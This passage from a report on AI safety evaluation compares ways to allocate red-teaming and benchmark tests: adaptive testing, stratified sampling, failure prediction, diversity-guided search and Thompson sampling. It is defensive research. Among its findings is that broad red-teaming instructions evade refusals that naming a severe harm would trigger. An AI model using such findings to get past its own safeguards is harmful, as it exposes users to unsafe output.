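| Benchmark | Requests in full benchmark | Requests needed with adaptive testing | Correlation with as many random requests |
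|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing saves so many requests partly because the benchmarks are far longer than a ranking requires. On AIR-Bench, 38 random requests were enough for a correlation of 0.93, and on HarmBench random requests did as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive testing had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

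Spagliardi and colleagues tested their method on held-out models but not on held-out requests. For AIR-Bench, each test used 72 other models' replies to all 5,694 requests, so adaptive testing saves effort only if testers reuse the benchmark on many models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that choosing requests adaptively has less advantage over choosing them at random as tests get longer. They held out a quarter of their models in each of 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and an over-refusal benchmark, score estimates based on ten adaptively chosen requests had 18% to 34% less error than those based on ten random ones. With 50 requests, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. They warn that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

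### Estimating a failure rate

A random sample of real requests gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. Stratified sampling can make it more precise. The tester divides requests into classes, tests a random sample from each, and weights the results by each class's share of real use:

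overall failure rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *f*ₕ,

where *W*ₕ is the share of real requests in class *h* and *f*ₕ is the failure rate in that class. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes several ways to divide the tests between classes. The most precise, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in each class proportional to *W*ₕ√(*f*ₕ(1 − *f*ₕ)).

Suppose a model fails on 40% of requests in a high-risk class that makes up 1% of real use, and on 0.1% of all other requests. Its overall failure rate is about 0.5%. The table compares three ways to use 1,000 tests.

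| Method | Low-risk tests | High-risk tests | Failures found | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | About 990 | About 10 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Neyman allocation | 865 | 135 | 55 | 0.11 |
| Focus on high risk | 100 | 900 | 360 | 0.31 |

Neyman allocation halves the standard error, and random sampling would need about 3,800 tests to match it. Neyman allocation still uses most of its tests on low-risk requests because they are so common that a small error in their failure rate affects the overall estimate. Focusing on high-risk requests finds by far the most failures but estimates the overall rate less precisely than random sampling. A tester who forgot to reweight the results would report a failure rate of 36% instead of 0.5%.

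Testers don't know the failure rates in advance, but they can use predicted rates instead. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the tester samples at random within each class and knows each class's share of real use. The predictions can also take little compute. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a smaller model can be used to choose useful tests for a larger one.

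Importance sampling gives each request its own chance of selection. The tester then weights each result by *p*/*q*, where *p* is how often the request occurs in real use and *q* is how often the test selects it. One failure on a request with a tiny chance of selection can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits this by mixing in requests drawn from real use. If they make up 20% of the tests, no weight can exceed 5. Angell and colleagues applied the same principle to a model's replies instead of to requests, which is how they estimated rare failures with so few samples.

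A small budget also limits how finely a tester can divide requests into classes. *FailureScope* (2026), which studies weaknesses of language models in general, treats three tests per class as the minimum for a reliable failure rate. With 25 tests and 25 classes, a tester who follows this rule must leave at least 17 classes untested.

### Finding hidden failures

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests whether a predictor can identify requests that seem safe but sometimes fail. Broadwater and Broadwater put the AIR-Bench requests to two small open models five times each and trained a predictor on the results. The predictor used each request's embedding and text features such as length and keywords. It then ranked requests whose intent did not appear in its training data.

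To check the ranking, Broadwater and Broadwater collected 150 new replies to each request. A hidden failure is a request that did not fail in the first five replies but failed at least once in the 150 new ones.

| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies judged unsafe, 5 per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of replies judged unsafe, 150 per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
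| Requests with no failure in the first 5 replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among these requests | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Hidden failures among the 10% ranked riskiest | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures that the riskiest 10% contained | 25.4% | 18.7% |

The extra replies hardly changed the failure rate, but they exposed 790 hidden failures in Qwen and 214 in Gemma. Testing only the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk would have found 201 of Qwen's hidden failures, compared with about 79 for a random 10%. Most hidden failures were outside the riskiest 10%, so a low predicted risk doesn't show that a request is safe.

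A much simpler method, picking the requests closest in meaning to known failures, did nearly as well as the predictor. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random testing in Qwen and 1.7 times as many in Gemma. The predictor's advantage may therefore come largely from finding requests similar to known failures. Picking requests by text features alone found 2.5 times as many failures as random testing in Qwen but only 1.1 times as many in Gemma, so a short list of a request's properties may guide testing much better on some models than on others.

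Judge errors could account for some of the hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies (kappa 0.60). If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, about 14% of requests with 150 safe replies will appear to fail at least once. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that false alarms were rarer, at least for that model. The predictor may still have learned which requests lead to judge errors.

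### Finding different kinds of failure

Red-teaming that follows known failures can produce many examples of the same problem. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared automated ways to choose tests, including on a safety task with six models. Each run lasted two hours, enough for roughly 900 tests.

One method, a failure-seeking search, kept and varied the combinations of subject and style that produced the least safe replies. Two diversified versions also favoured requests unlike the failures already found. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted the groups each method reached. The table gives averages over the six models.

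| Method | Failures found per run | Share of failure groups reached |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-seeking search | 207 | 50% |
| Diversified search, first version | 115 | 60% |
| Diversified search, second version | 120 | 58% |
| Random testing | 77 | 65% |

At 900 tests per run, the failure-seeking search found about 23 failures per 100 tests, compared with 13 for the diversified versions and 9 for random testing. The failure-seeking search was also the least varied.

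Sorokin and colleagues cut each method's results down to the number of failures found by the least productive method. The last column therefore measures how varied a method's failures are, but not how many kinds the method finds in two hours. The failure-seeking search found almost three times as many failures as random testing, so it may have reached more groups in total. Some of its extra failures may also be judge errors, since it favoured whatever the judge scored as least safe.

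### Dividing tests between weak spots and unexplored areas

A tester can keep returning to known weak spots while still trying neglected areas. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, do this for 12 categories of risk with a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with *f* failures in *n* tests, they draw a random number from the distribution

Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1),

which describes the plausible values of the failure rate. They then test the category with the highest draw.

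Suppose one category has had 5 failures in 100 tests and another has had none in 2. The second category gets the higher draw about 84% of the time, because its failure rate could still be high. After 20 tests without a failure, that chance falls to about 31%. Neglected categories therefore get tested early, then less often if they keep producing no failures.

On every model with results for both methods, *CART* found more failures than replaying a fixed set of test cases. But *CART* also used an AI model to write new requests, while the comparison reused stored ones unchanged, so the gain may come from the new requests and not from how *CART* divided its tests. Zhang, Lv and colleagues also caution that their results don't estimate how often failures occur in real use.

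Thompson sampling in this form treats all failures as equally important. Following the reasoning behind the previous section's allocation formula, a developer could multiply each draw by the severity of a typical failure and by how often people make such requests. The developer would then keep testing a rare but catastrophic category even if its failure rate looked low.

Testers can also reserve part of the budget for neglected classes. Suppose a tester sets aside 200 of 1,000 tests and gives ten to each of 20 such classes. Ten tests will reveal at least one failure 97% of the time in a class where the model fails on 30% of requests, but only about 10% of the time in a class where it fails on 1%. This reserve can find large gaps in safety training, but finding rare failures takes many more tests or the forecasting methods described earlier.

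None of these experiments divided the tests using a regression on subject, wording, language and the other properties. A fair trial could follow the design suggested earlier for training data, with people checking the failures and counting the distinct problems found by each way of dividing the tests.

### Bias from past red-teaming

A predictor trained on past red-teaming partly learns which requests people tested most. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests in each of two classes, but red teamers tried 900 requests from the first class and 100 from the second. They will find about 45 failures in the first class and 5 in the second. If they record only the failures, a predictor trained on those counts may send 90% of the next tests to the first class. Most of the new failures will then come from that class too, which will seem to confirm the prediction.

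Keeping the refusals as well would solve this simple problem, because the failure rates would then be equal. But it gives no information about untested classes and doesn't correct for differences in effort. If red teamers keep refining requests in one class until they succeed, that class will look riskier than one they tried only briefly.

Reusing old data can pass these gaps on to new tests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners who reuse a dataset often inherit its categories of harm. One practitioner kept only requests whose replies a classifier had flagged as harmful, which removes the refusals needed to calculate a failure rate. *STAR* (2024) points out that most red-teaming is in English and that red teamers often lack demographic diversity, so they may miss risks to other groups. Even a well-tested set of requests may reflect the models its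 writers used, as with the ROK-FORTRESS requests that red teamers refined on American models.

Red teamers' instructions also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions to focus on physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy, at three levels of detail. An AI model acted as the red teamer against five open models. The table shows the failure rate in 20,812 usable tests.

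| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Intermediate | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Giving the AI red teamer more specific instructions raised the failure rate only for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the target models, the most specific instructions cut the rate for physical harm from 13.9% to 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that explicitly naming a severe harm triggered refusals that broader requests avoided. Giving red teamers a precise target from a predictor could therefore lead them to find fewer failures. But people may respond differently from the AI red teamer, and the failure rate doesn't show whether broad instructions led to less serious failures.

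After accounting for other factors, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of failure by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If a red-teaming exercise finds few failures of a particular kind, the instructions may be part of the reason.

### How organisations allocate tests

Published accounts give little detail about how organisations divide their tests between kinds of request. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and compared them on thirteen features. These include the instructions, time limits and red teamers' expertise, but not how tests were divided between kinds of harm. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

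Where details are available, red-teaming exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some had a fixed number of queries, while others continued until they met a stopping criterion. In 2022, Anthropic asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while the instructions for a 2025 exercise involving the UK AI Security Institute named a specific risk area and listed its subcategories. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* set out 22 categories before starting, and another sorted people's conversations with the model into six types of risk afterwards.

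SORRY-Bench has ten requests for every subject it lists, including subjects where models rarely fail. OpenAI's harder test set, described earlier, concentrates on cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes it better suited to checking whether a new model has fixed known weaknesses, but it can miss new weaknesses in subjects that earlier models handled well.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend that leading developers and evaluators adopt item response theory. This method could make routine comparisons cheaper, leaving more of the budget for estimating failure rates and looking for new failures. Outsiders could interpret the results more easily if developers also published the number of tests and failures for each kind of harm and explained how they chose the requests.
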